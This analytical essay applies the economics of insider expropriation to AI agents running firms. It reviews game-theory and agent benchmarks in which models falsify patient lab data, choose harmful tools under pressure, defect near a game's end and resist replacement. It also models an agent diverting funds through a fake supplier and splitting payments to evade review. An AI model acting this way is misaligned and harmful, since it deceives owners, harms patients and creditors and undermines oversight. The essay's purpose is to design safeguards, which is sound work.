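Even partners who see the danger may be unable to reduce what they have at stake. A rose buyer can order fewer flowers next week, and a short-term lender can refuse to renew a loan. A minority shareholder can sell his shares, but the money he originally invested stays in the firm, under the family's control. When a crisis arrives without warning, outside shareholders can therefore do little to reduce the family's temptation to expropriate, although many of them also have little future business with the family to lose.

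The timing of an agent's rewards can make this worse. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, showed that when a principal keeps her side of each agreement but the agent may break his, the most efficient arrangements eventually move to terms that are as good for the agent as any efficient self-enforcing arrangement allows. The prospect of better terms gives the agent a reason to behave well now, but it also makes much of his loyalty depend on the relationship lasting. Suppose he can gain 30 by defecting this year or receive a bonus of 50 next year if he stays honest. If he is sure the firm will survive and values next year's money at 95% of this year's, the bonus is worth 47.5 to him and he stays honest. If he comes to believe, with the terms unchanged, that the firm has only a 60% chance of surviving to pay it, the bonus is worth 28.5 and he defects.

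## How do AI systems behave when the future shrinks or a business is failing?

Some AI systems cheat a partner far more often when their dealings are likely to end soon, while others keep cooperating even when they have no selfish reason to. When honest work could not meet a business target, nine of twelve recent systems falsified data or broke other rules in at least a quarter of trials. Unlike those who studied Asian share prices, researchers in these experiments could observe misconduct directly and change one condition at a time. But no experiment put a system in charge of outside investors' money as the firm's prospects worsened.

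The systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce text in reply to instructions. In AI, an agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running commands on a computer or ordering inventory.

### Changing the chance of another round

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and ten simple strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. Each match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, which the models knew. Against a partner who cooperated, a player earned 2 more points by defecting than by cooperating. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 more points per round than mutual defection. The table gives the continuation value that these payoffs imply, ignoring a cap of 30 rounds, and how often two of the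 models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gain from defecting | Continuation value | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 2 | 6 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2 | 0.7 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the condition for honest dealing predicts. When the chance of a match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%, the future lost two-thirds of its value but was still worth three times the gain from defecting, and cooperation fell only slightly. When the chance was 75%, the future was worth less than the gain, and Gemini almost stopped cooperating. Retaliation alone can't explain this, because every match started with no history and about three-quarters of the matches at 75% lasted a single round.

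OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the shortest games, where cooperation made the least sense. Strategies that scored above average became more common from one phase of the tournament to the next, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases.

Two older models differed in the same way, though Payne and Alloui-Cros did not test them at 75%. As the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

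The models also wrote a short reason for each move. In a sample from the shortest games, Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in 146 of 148 cases. It cooperated in only one of those 146, and in that one it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. This suggests the calculation influenced the move, but it is a single case.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. They also instructed every model to maximise its total score, so Gemini was following instructions when it defected. The result is good evidence that the model can work out when cheating is advantageous, but much weaker evidence that it would cheat someone it was supposed to serve.

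### The same experiment on people and on models

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six language models instead of undergraduates. They used the payoffs under which defecting gains 35 points, so the continuation value exceeds the gain only when the chance of another round is three quarters. The next table shows how often people and models cooperated.

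| Game | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10% | 22% | 25% | 38% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10% | 38% | 38% | 25% | 25% | 3% | 0% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 47% | 41% | 31% | 21% | 3% | 2% |
| No chance of another round | 9% | 31% | 63% | 100% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Chance of one half | 27% | 48% | 65% | 100% | 23% | 9% | 2% |
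| Chance of three quarters | 38% | 37% | 66% | 99% | 14% | 4% | 1% |

The models responded much less than people did to the chance of another round. Their overall cooperation rate rose only from 33% to 38%, and all of that increase came as the chance went from zero to one half. When the chance rose above one half, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less, even though the future was then worth more.

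A game with no chance of another round is the same as a one-round game, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time under the first description and 38% of the time under the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models react to the mere mention of a possible future. If so, small changes in wording can affect some models' behavior more than the incentives do.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated less in shorter games of known length. But the models' percentages for one-round games are all multiples of 1/32, so each may be based on as few as 32 decisions. The gap between GPT-4o's 22% and 31% for the same game would then be a difference of three decisions.

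OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, almost always defected, even when the continuation value was 90 and cooperation could have been worthwhile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reasoned at length before answering, but it cooperated about two-thirds of the time in the games with an uncertain end, so reasoning alone does not make a model defect.

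Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, found reasoning models more responsive to the future than Zheng and colleagues did. In their main game, one agent can give up something to provide another with a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, so an agent has a selfish reason to help only if others hear about it and later treat it better. Reasoning models tended to withhold help when nobody would hear of it and to help when a good reputation would benefit them. Chat models, which answer directly, often helped even when it was against their interest. GPT-4o mini, for example, helped 36% of the time when agents could not pass on what they had seen, which fits its behaviour in the tournaments.

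*CoopEval* (2026) found nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. It tested ways of sustaining cooperation between language models, including a record of each player's past conduct. The record worked better when another round was less likely. The models also cooperated less with a player who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history yet, which gives players little reason to build a good record.

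### When the last round is known

A firm in liquidation has a known end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in ten-round games whose length the players knew. In the last round, a player can defect without fear of retaliation, and human subjects usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through the ninth, but never cooperated in the tenth. That drop would have been hard to predict from the earlier rounds. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rarely cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and still did so 56% and 57% of the time in the last.

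Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models, though he allows that they may simply not apply end-of-game reasoning. Opus 4.6 may not have reacted to the end of the game at all. Its opponents were fixed strategies, some of which always defect. Overall, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after an opponent had defected. If about 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, these rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round ten. The decline from nearly 100% could therefore be ordinary retaliation. Retaliation can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's fall to zero, because some opponents were still cooperating.

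The largest models played each opponent only once per game, so their percentages are imprecise, but the differences between models are too large to be chance. Those differences also changed between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, overall cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A finding that Gemini defects when the future is short may therefore not hold for the next Gemini model.

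Models can keep cooperating when they don't know that the end is coming. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number, not the total. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The players could also send each other messages, which may have helped, so the contrast with Affonso's games is weak evidence at best.

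Some agents begin to defect before the last round. In the game used in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each agent chooses a number and can profit at the other's expense by choosing a higher one. One agent, whose cooperative choice was 3.75, went up to 4.5 in the second-to-last round and 5.25 in the last, which was the most profitable reply to the other agent's choice. This resembles a slow decline in loyalty as time runs out, although it is only one short run.

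Agents can also learn to defect at the end of a game. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents played a series of games and carried lessons from one to the next. In three-round games they soon learned to defect in round three. One agent, running on the model Mixtral, explained that its partner would have no later round in which to respond. Another agent learned that cooperation is fragile and later applied that lesson to a longer game with different rules, where it didn't fit. Experience of short relationships may therefore make an agent a worse partner in long ones.

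Smaller models seem unable to reason backwards from the end of a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens in games that might always continue than in games of fixed length, yet it did not defect in the last round of the fixed games. Even smaller models showed no difference between the two kinds of game. The 32-billion-parameter model appears to associate open-ended games with cooperation without working out what a last round means. If so, more capable models may be more likely to exploit a known end, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

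### Targets that honest work cannot reach

A manager of a failing business has more choices than a player in a prisoner's dilemma, and most of the manager's victims can't retaliate. Two early tests put language models in roughly this position. In 2023, Apollo Research tested whether a model would engage in insider trading. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti and colleagues, 2024) cast models as a chief executive who could use customers' funds to cover losses. The second test is the closest parallel to an Asian controlling shareholder, but the models in both tests are several generations old.

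*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated workplace tasks in which an agent could miss a performance target or break a rule to meet it. In one task, the agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, which could be cancelled if the agent invited fewer, but only 30 patients were eligible. An agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of the other 25, with the excuse that the results were probably data entry errors.

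They gave each task in two forms. The incentivised form told the agent what result would count as success, and the mandated form told it to make sure of that result. A panel of four language models then judged whether the agent had intentionally broken a rule. The 2026 version covers twelve models, including these six:

| Model | Violations, incentivised | Violations, mandated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
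| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Across paired runs of all twelve models, agents broke a rule in 29% of runs with an incentive and 34% of runs with a direct order. The order therefore made fairly little difference on average, and many agents falsified a result without being ordered to.

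Li and colleagues conclude that pressure to meet a target can be enough to override a model's ethical constraints. Their comparison can't establish this because both versions include the pressure. To measure its effect, they would also have needed a version in which nothing important depended on the target. The experiment shows how often agents cheat when the honest result falls short, but not how much less they would cheat in a healthy business.

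Newer models were not reliably better. Li and colleagues ran the same tasks on earlier versions of nine of the models. The violation rate rose from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5 and from 40% for Grok 4.1 to 63% for Grok 4.20. Five of the nine families improved, but each improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

### Pressure against no pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did include a condition without pressure. Each agent had a task and two tools that could complete it, a safe one and a harmful one that came with an explicit warning about its consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent that refused to use the harmful one could not finish. The tasks involved dangerous work such as cyberattacks, which the tools only simulated.

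The agents then received messages that applied increasing pressure of one of six kinds: time, money, scarce resources, the chance to gain power, self-preservation, or awareness of being evaluated. Financial pressure and self-preservation are closest to what a manager faces when a firm is failing or its owners plan to replace him.

For all four models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight in their summary, agents chose the harmful tool significantly more often under high pressure than under none. All six kinds of pressure had this effect, though their strength varied between model families. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score under pressure, at 79%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. These results are better evidence than Li and colleagues' that trouble itself makes agents behave worse, because agents had the same tools to choose from with and without pressure.

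These pressure tests don't show that the agents misbehaved because their future had lost value. In the prisoner's dilemma, a short future removes a reason to cooperate. In the pressure tests, the agent faces a loss that misconduct might prevent, so an agent that cared more about the future would have more reason to cheat. Concern for the future could therefore lead the same agent to cooperate in a long game and to falsify records to save a project.

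Such an agent resembles an owner in the Asian crisis who moves money out of a healthy company to keep a weak one alive. An owner who strips a company with no future behaves more like Gemini in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending.

The agents in Li and colleagues' tasks also took nothing for themselves. The one that rewrote patients' results was trying to reach its operator's target, and the harm would have fallen on patients and anyone who relied on the trial. This was misconduct under pressure rather than expropriation, closer to a manager inflating the accounts than to a family tunneling assets to its own company.

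### Losing money without doing wrong

An agent can also ruin a business without breaking any rule. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether language models can stay coherent over a long job by having them run a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over time, which is a failure of competence.

*AutoVend* (2026) made the job harder by having a single agent manage 20 machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices, where demand differs. The machines share a warehouse, and every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based stock-control program, so newer agents can still lose money through bad decisions about what to send where.

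An owner who saw only the bank balance couldn't tell an honest agent that lost money through mistakes from one that was diverting it. Outside investors in Asia had a similar problem when a firm's revenue was low. The problem gets worse in a slump, because a struggling business is harder to run and an honest agent would probably make more costly mistakes. A simulation that measured only profits would show a decline whether or not the agent had become less honest.

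Li and colleagues' scoring partly separates intentional violations from negligence. Judges scored each run from 0 to 5. Scores up to 2 covered safe conduct, lapses the agent corrected and negligence, while scores of 3 or more meant an intentional violation. Llama 4 Maverick had fewer intentional violations than GPT-5.5 (16% against 21%), but its average score was more than twice as high (1.68 against 0.71). Even if all of Llama's intentional violations had scored 5, its other runs must have averaged about 1, so negligence or corrected lapses were common among them.

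A low rate of intentional violations therefore doesn't always indicate good character, because a weak agent may fail to notice that it could cheat, or try and fail. Its violation rate could rise as it gets more capable, even if its priorities stay the same.

### Wording, roles and being tested

Small changes to a scenario can greatly change how an agent behaves. In two almost identical tasks from Li and colleagues, the agent analysed experimental data, checked whether the results passed a statistical threshold and wrote a report. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal. This gap is almost as large as the one between the best and worst of the twelve models. Neither task is a sound basis for predicting how an agent would report a company's losses to shareholders.

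The names of tools also affect which ones AI systems choose. When Sehwag and colleagues gave harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left their functions and warnings unchanged, OpenAI's o4-mini chose them much more often, and its score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. This suggests that ordinary commercial language could be a risk for an agent in a business. The agent might accept a transfer to a related company if it is labelled a "liquidity adjustment", even if it would refuse to "divert funds".

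The agents broke rules while working towards a target, but mostly not out of ignorance. When Li and colleagues later asked each model, in a separate exchange, to judge its own runs, Grok 4.20 identified 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and GPT-5.5 identified 14 of 17.

A model that can recognise misconduct might also recognise an artificial test, which could bias the results in either direction. It may behave better than it would in a real firm because it suspects its ethics are being tested, or it may falsify records because it treats the scenario as fiction in which no real patient or investor will suffer. Claude Opus 4.7's clean record over 80 runs could reflect a reliable habit of following rules, a suspicion that it was being tested, or both. Even taken at face value, that record is compatible with failures in up to about 9% of scenarios of this kind.

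Role-play is a particular problem in the prisoner's dilemma because the game appears in so many textbooks. Models in the tournaments often named famous strategies when giving their reasons. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful, and Gemini's sharp response to the 75% condition supports this. But the standard textbook advice is also to defect when a game is about to end, and a model could follow that advice in the game but not with a client. Affonso planned to test the games under different cover stories but did not do so at scale, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to business.

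Instructions may affect an AI agent's behavior more than temptation does. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which language models complied with dishonest requests 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people. In the Asian firms, the controlling family gave the orders, and some employees and directors may have hesitated to carry them out. Two of UEM's independent directors resigned. An agent that complies nearly every time would remove that hesitation, even if it never cheated without being told to.

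## What follows for firms run by AI agents?

In an AI-run firm, AI agents make most of the operating decisions on behalf of human owners. If such an agent followed the same incentives as the insiders in the earlier models, the risk of expropriation would be highest when its job was about to end and the firm still had plenty of cash. But many agents may have nothing to gain from a firm's future. Owners are probably safer relying on outside checks that block improper payments than on an agent whose honesty depends on future business.

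### From insiders to agents

The table matches the terms of the earlier models to an AI agent. Here, saying that an agent values something means only that it tends to choose actions that get more of it.

| Term | Controlling family in 1997 | Agent in an AI-run firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the outcome | Share of the profits | Computing time, a larger budget or progress towards a goal, if these depend on how the firm does |
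| Cost of being caught | Lawsuits, fines, wary investors | Shutdown, retraining or loss of access to accounts |
| Return on staying honest | Future profits and the chance to raise money again | Whatever the agent gets from continuing to operate |
| Expected length of the relationship | How long the firm survives | How long both the firm and the agent's place in it survive |

AI agents will probably not receive wages. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, thought this would make little difference to economists' models of delegation, because another resource could replace the wage. For example, an AI needs computing power to run, so an agent might divert some of it to its own purposes.

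Punishment is harder to adapt to AI agents. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that legal penalties add no deterrent for an AI that already expects its owners to shut it down. An agent in a firm about to close is in much the same position.

Carlier and Davidson note that copying an AI is far easier than training another worker, and that the resulting competition might limit how much each agent can extract from its owner. This saves the owner money in ordinary years, but it also weakens the agent's incentive to stay honest, because an agent that gets almost nothing from its job can cheat without risking much.

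Several events could reduce an agent's continuation value, and some leave more for it to take than others. Insolvency usually drains the firm's cash as well, so the temptation to take it may soon pass. Replacement by a newer model is common and can end an agent's future at a healthy firm that still has plenty of cash. According to the newsletter article *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 less than a year after releasing it, under a policy that guarantees sixty days' notice. Suppose an agent gains 5 a month from its position and values later months as much as the current one. If it expects to stay another twelve months, its future there is worth 60. Once it learns that it has two months left, that value falls to 10.

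If an owner removes an agent's access to the bank account before announcing that its role will shrink, the agent can take little. If the owner instead announces the change a month ahead and leaves the access in place, the agent has less to lose by stealing while it can still reach the money.

### Where the match fails

A controlling family could move money to a company it owned outright, but an AI agent cannot own a company. Salib and Goldstein note that the agent's owner can also legally confiscate anything it earns. The agent might still pay a human accomplice or rent computers for its own use, but only if it had a purpose for them. Carlier and Davidson add that some systems shut down after each run, which makes it harder for them to carry gains forward.

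It is also unclear whose future at the company would affect an agent's choices. The agent in a trading company might be a series of short runs of one model, each working from notes left by the previous run. A run that ends this evening has no future at the company, although the model may work there for years. The answer depends on how training shaped the model, so it can't be deduced from theory.

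There is some evidence that models respond to the prospect of replacement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes tests with fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and misbehaved when it had no ethical way to avoid being replaced. But *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that newer Claude models are much less averse to retirement than older ones. Starlight's essay is unfinished, and she wrote it on behalf of a group that objects to how companies retire models. If she is right, an owner can't assume that the next model will value its future as the last one did.

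Some agents may not respond to incentives at all. In experiments, several models kept cooperating when they had no selfish reason to, and losing a customer would not change how such an agent behaves. Shareholders in Asia had no comparable protection, since nobody could train a controlling family to be honest. However, the agent's developer, rather than the firm's owners, does most of the training, and an agent that behaves well in ordinary tests may not do so in a crisis that the tests did not cover.

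An AI-run firm can also have a controlling shareholder. A family whose control rights far exceed its cash-flow rights still gains from tunneling if an agent makes the payments, and an obedient agent with no stake of its own would make tunneling easier.

### A trading company loses its main customer

Suppose an AI agent sets prices and pays suppliers for a company that resells machine parts to factories. The owners let the agent use some computing time for a goal of its own. The amount is proportional to sales and is now worth 5 a month. The agent could instead pay 40 to a fake supplier, which would rent computers for the same goal. The owners would discover this within a month and shut the agent down.

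If the agent gives next month a weight of 0.9, its future at the company is worth nine times its computing allowance of 5, or 45. That is more than the 40 it could take from the company's bank account, so it stays honest. Then a customer that accounted for 40% of sales leaves. The computing allowance falls to 3, and the weight on next month falls to 0.8 because the company may close. The agent's future there is now worth four times 3, or 12, which is less than the 40 it could still take.

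Now suppose an independent reviewer checks each supplier against delivery records before the bank releases a payment. The reviewer blocks 90% of improper payments, so an attempt to take 40 yields only 4 on average. The agent also loses its job after any attempt.

| Situation | Money within reach | Continuation value | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main customer still buying | 40 | 45 | stays honest | stays honest |
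| Customer has just left | 40 | 12 | diverts money | stays honest |
| Some months later, with less cash | 10 | 12 | stays honest | stays honest |
| Last month before replacement | 40 | 0 | diverts money | tries, but usually fails |

In its last month, the agent has nothing to lose, so it will try even with a one in ten chance of success. The reviewer still reduces the owners' average loss from 40 to 4, because blocking a payment works even when the agent doesn't fear punishment.

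An agent with no goal of its own could be dangerous in another way. If the owners have told it to meet a monthly sales target, it may invent sales when the customer leaves, much as agents in experiments falsified data when honest work fell short. A promise of future business would not help, and might make things worse if the agent invented the sales to keep the company alive. The reviewer could catch this by comparing reported sales with money received.

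### Many copies of one model

Suppose 1,000 companies suffer the same shock, and each manager has a 5% chance of diverting money. If the managers are people who decide independently, about 50 will do it, and almost certainly fewer than 80. If one model runs every company and all its copies respond alike, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 divert money and a 95% chance that none do. The average is 50 in both cases, but an insurer that can pay only 100 claims would almost certainly stay solvent with the human managers and would have a 5% chance of ruin with the AI agents.

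Real copies would respond less uniformly, because companies give their agents different instructions and small changes in wording can greatly affect behaviour. But if one copy stole, lenders would still have good reason to suspect the others and might withdraw credit from companies whose agents had taken nothing. Those agents would then have less to lose by stealing. Using one model does have advantages, because tests of one copy provide evidence about the rest and the developer can correct them all.

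Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has warned that an automated corporation might "take the money and run", and that society could eventually face a "correlated automation failure" from which it could not recover. The economist Robin Hanson quotes him in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* and replies that this fear doesn't fit the large economic literature on agents who fail the people they work for. Stuart Armstrong answers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents betray their employers when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions that can stop them. The Asian crisis gives Armstrong some support, since falls were larger where investor protection was less effective. But institutions in the crisis countries had to restrain many families with different interests, while those overseeing AI-run firms may have to restrain thousands of copies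 of one agent.

### Checks that survive a bad year

A company that has just lost 40% of its sales needs its payment reviewer most, but it will also look for costs to cut, and the reviewer is an obvious candidate. If a cheaper review blocks only half of improper payments, an attempt to take 40 is worth 20 on average. That exceeds the agent's continuation value of 12, so the agent tries to divert the money.

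Owners could prevent this by paying for reviews in advance, or lenders could pay for them and choose the reviewer. A bank could also refuse payments to accounts the reviewer has not approved. Public enforcement depends less on one company's profits, but Malaysia's waivers show that officials may relax the rules in a crisis too.

Reviews also delay payments, and a company short of cash may need to pay a supplier the same day. Reviewing only large payments and payments to new suppliers or related parties would cause fewer delays, although a capable agent could then avoid review by splitting a large payment into small ones.

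A human reviewer may not understand what a more capable agent is doing, and an AI reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may share its faults. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals can arise between AI agents as well as between agents and people. If so, the owners have to supervise the AI reviewer too. A reviewer that runs on a different model and cannot make payments would be safer.

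### Duties that change near insolvency

British company law requires directors to give more weight to creditors' interests as a company gets into financial trouble. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA* (2022). In May 2009 the directors of a company called AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was solvent but had pollution liabilities of uncertain size. It went into insolvent administration in 2018, and BTI, which had acquired AWA's legal claims, tried to recover the dividend from the directors.

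The court held that directors must consider creditors' interests when a company is insolvent or close to it, or when insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. The worse the company's difficulties, the more weight those interests carry, and they come first once such a liquidation or administration is inevitable. Shareholders can't authorise a breach of this duty. BTI lost because a real risk of insolvency at some later date is not enough to trigger it.

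An AI-run firm could build a similar rule into its agent's permissions. As insolvency became more likely, the agent would first need outside approval to pay owners and related companies, and then would be blocked from paying them at all. The rule against shareholder authorisation would be especially useful for an obedient agent, because a controlling shareholder's order would no longer be enough to release the money.

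Someone still has to judge how likely insolvency is. If the agent prepares the forecast, it can delay the restriction by overstating future sales, so an outsider should make the estimate from bank records. The legal duty may also start too late. The trading company is most exposed just after its customer leaves, when it still has cash and insolvency may be possible but not yet probable. AWA's directors were free to pay their dividend in a similar position. An earlier trigger would protect more money but also block legitimate payments by companies that were going to survive.

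Recovering an improper transfer can undo some of the harm, but it is unlikely to deter the agent. An agent without property can't repay anything, and the Sequana judgment came thirteen years after the dividend, when an AI model would probably be long retired. Claims against the recipients or the human directors make more sense, and would discourage people from using an agent to do what they could not do openly. The creditor duty also does little to protect minority shareholders, who would need a separate rule on unfair deals with related companies.

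### Promises about an agent's future

Another approach is to give the agent more to lose. Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They fear that humans and AIs with conflicting goals will each try to disable the other first. They think a right not to be shut down would not solve this, because humans would have to give up too much to keep that promise for it to be credible. Trade benefits both sides, so each has a reason to let it continue.

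In their illustration, each side earns 3 from a trade, while a successful attack on the other side earns 5,000. Cooperation has earned more than the attack after 1,667 trades. They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if each side values each trade at 0.99 times the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 300. That factor would have to exceed 0.9994 for the series to be worth more than 5,000. A retirement date would also fix the number of rounds in advance, and they acknowledge that cooperation fails when that number is fixed.

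Their argument is more convincing for a single company, where there is much less to take. If an agent could divert 40 and earned 3 from each honest trade, a weight of about 0.93 on future trades would be enough to keep it honest. A court can also enforce an ordinary sales contract after a breach, but nobody could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity once it had been broken.

Property rights would, however, give the agent somewhere to put stolen money. Salib and Goldstein consider the broader objection that AIs could use their wealth to become dangerous. They reply that trade would remain better than conflict for all but extremely powerful AIs, and that the law could make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm people. They accept that the argument fails if humans have nothing left that AIs want.

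Owners could also offer specific deals. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, suggest paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. They expect an AI that could take over to refuse, but one with poor alternatives might accept. Suppose that after the customer leaves, the trading company's owners offer the agent 15 to report the weakness in their payment system. Added to its continuation value of 12, this makes honesty worth 27. That is less than the 40 the agent could take without a reviewer but more than the 4 it could expect with one, so deals like this work best alongside outside checks.

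The agent must also believe the offer. This is difficult because people control so much of what an AI sees and remembers, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains. An owner who hides a retirement date to keep an agent honest may make later promises less credible. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research group Forethought, proposes a policy that AI companies could adopt to make their statements to models more believable, but only as a starting point. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that people can verifiably complete soon. Such a deal would suit an agent with two months left better than a promise for the distant future.

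In 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement but does not promise to act on their preferences. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It did not commit to doing the same for other models.

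These commitments may give a model less reason to resist replacement, because retirement no longer has to be permanent. They don't give it more reason to handle a company's money honestly, since Anthropic keeps the weights however the model behaved. A reward that depended on a clean audit would encourage honesty more, but the agent would have to trust that the reward would arrive after its job ended. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights also lasts only as long as Anthropic does, so it would be less reliable if Anthropic were in trouble.

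All such promises assume that the agent wants something. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that it is hard to discuss deals with AI without treating it like a person. If the agent has no lasting preferences, a promise has no effect on it. Anthropic also sees training as part of the answer to misbehaviour by AI models facing replacement, and training may help where promises don't.

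### How far economic theory reaches

Carlier and Davidson doubted that economists' existing models could reveal much about AI. The models' results often change when the assumptions change slightly, so they give no general answer to how much an AI agent would extract from its owner. Most models also assume that the employer knows every action available to the agent. After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the employer was worse at reasoning than the agent.

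In the trading company example, the owners know about the fake supplier, the 40 and the agent's wish for computing time. A real owner might know none of these, and a small change in any of the numbers could reverse the result. The example can help identify which facts matter, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a real agent is to steal.

Carlier and Davidson also thought that repeated dealings would probably not keep very powerful AIs honest. An AI that police and courts could not restrain might copy itself, coerce people or work with other AIs instead of trading with humans. They were more optimistic that people could enforce agreements with weaker agents, partly because people would quickly stop using AIs if the agreements proved unenforceable. A reader of their post questioned this, and the Asian experience gives good reason to doubt it, since foreign investors put money into the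 region's firms for years with few enforceable rights.
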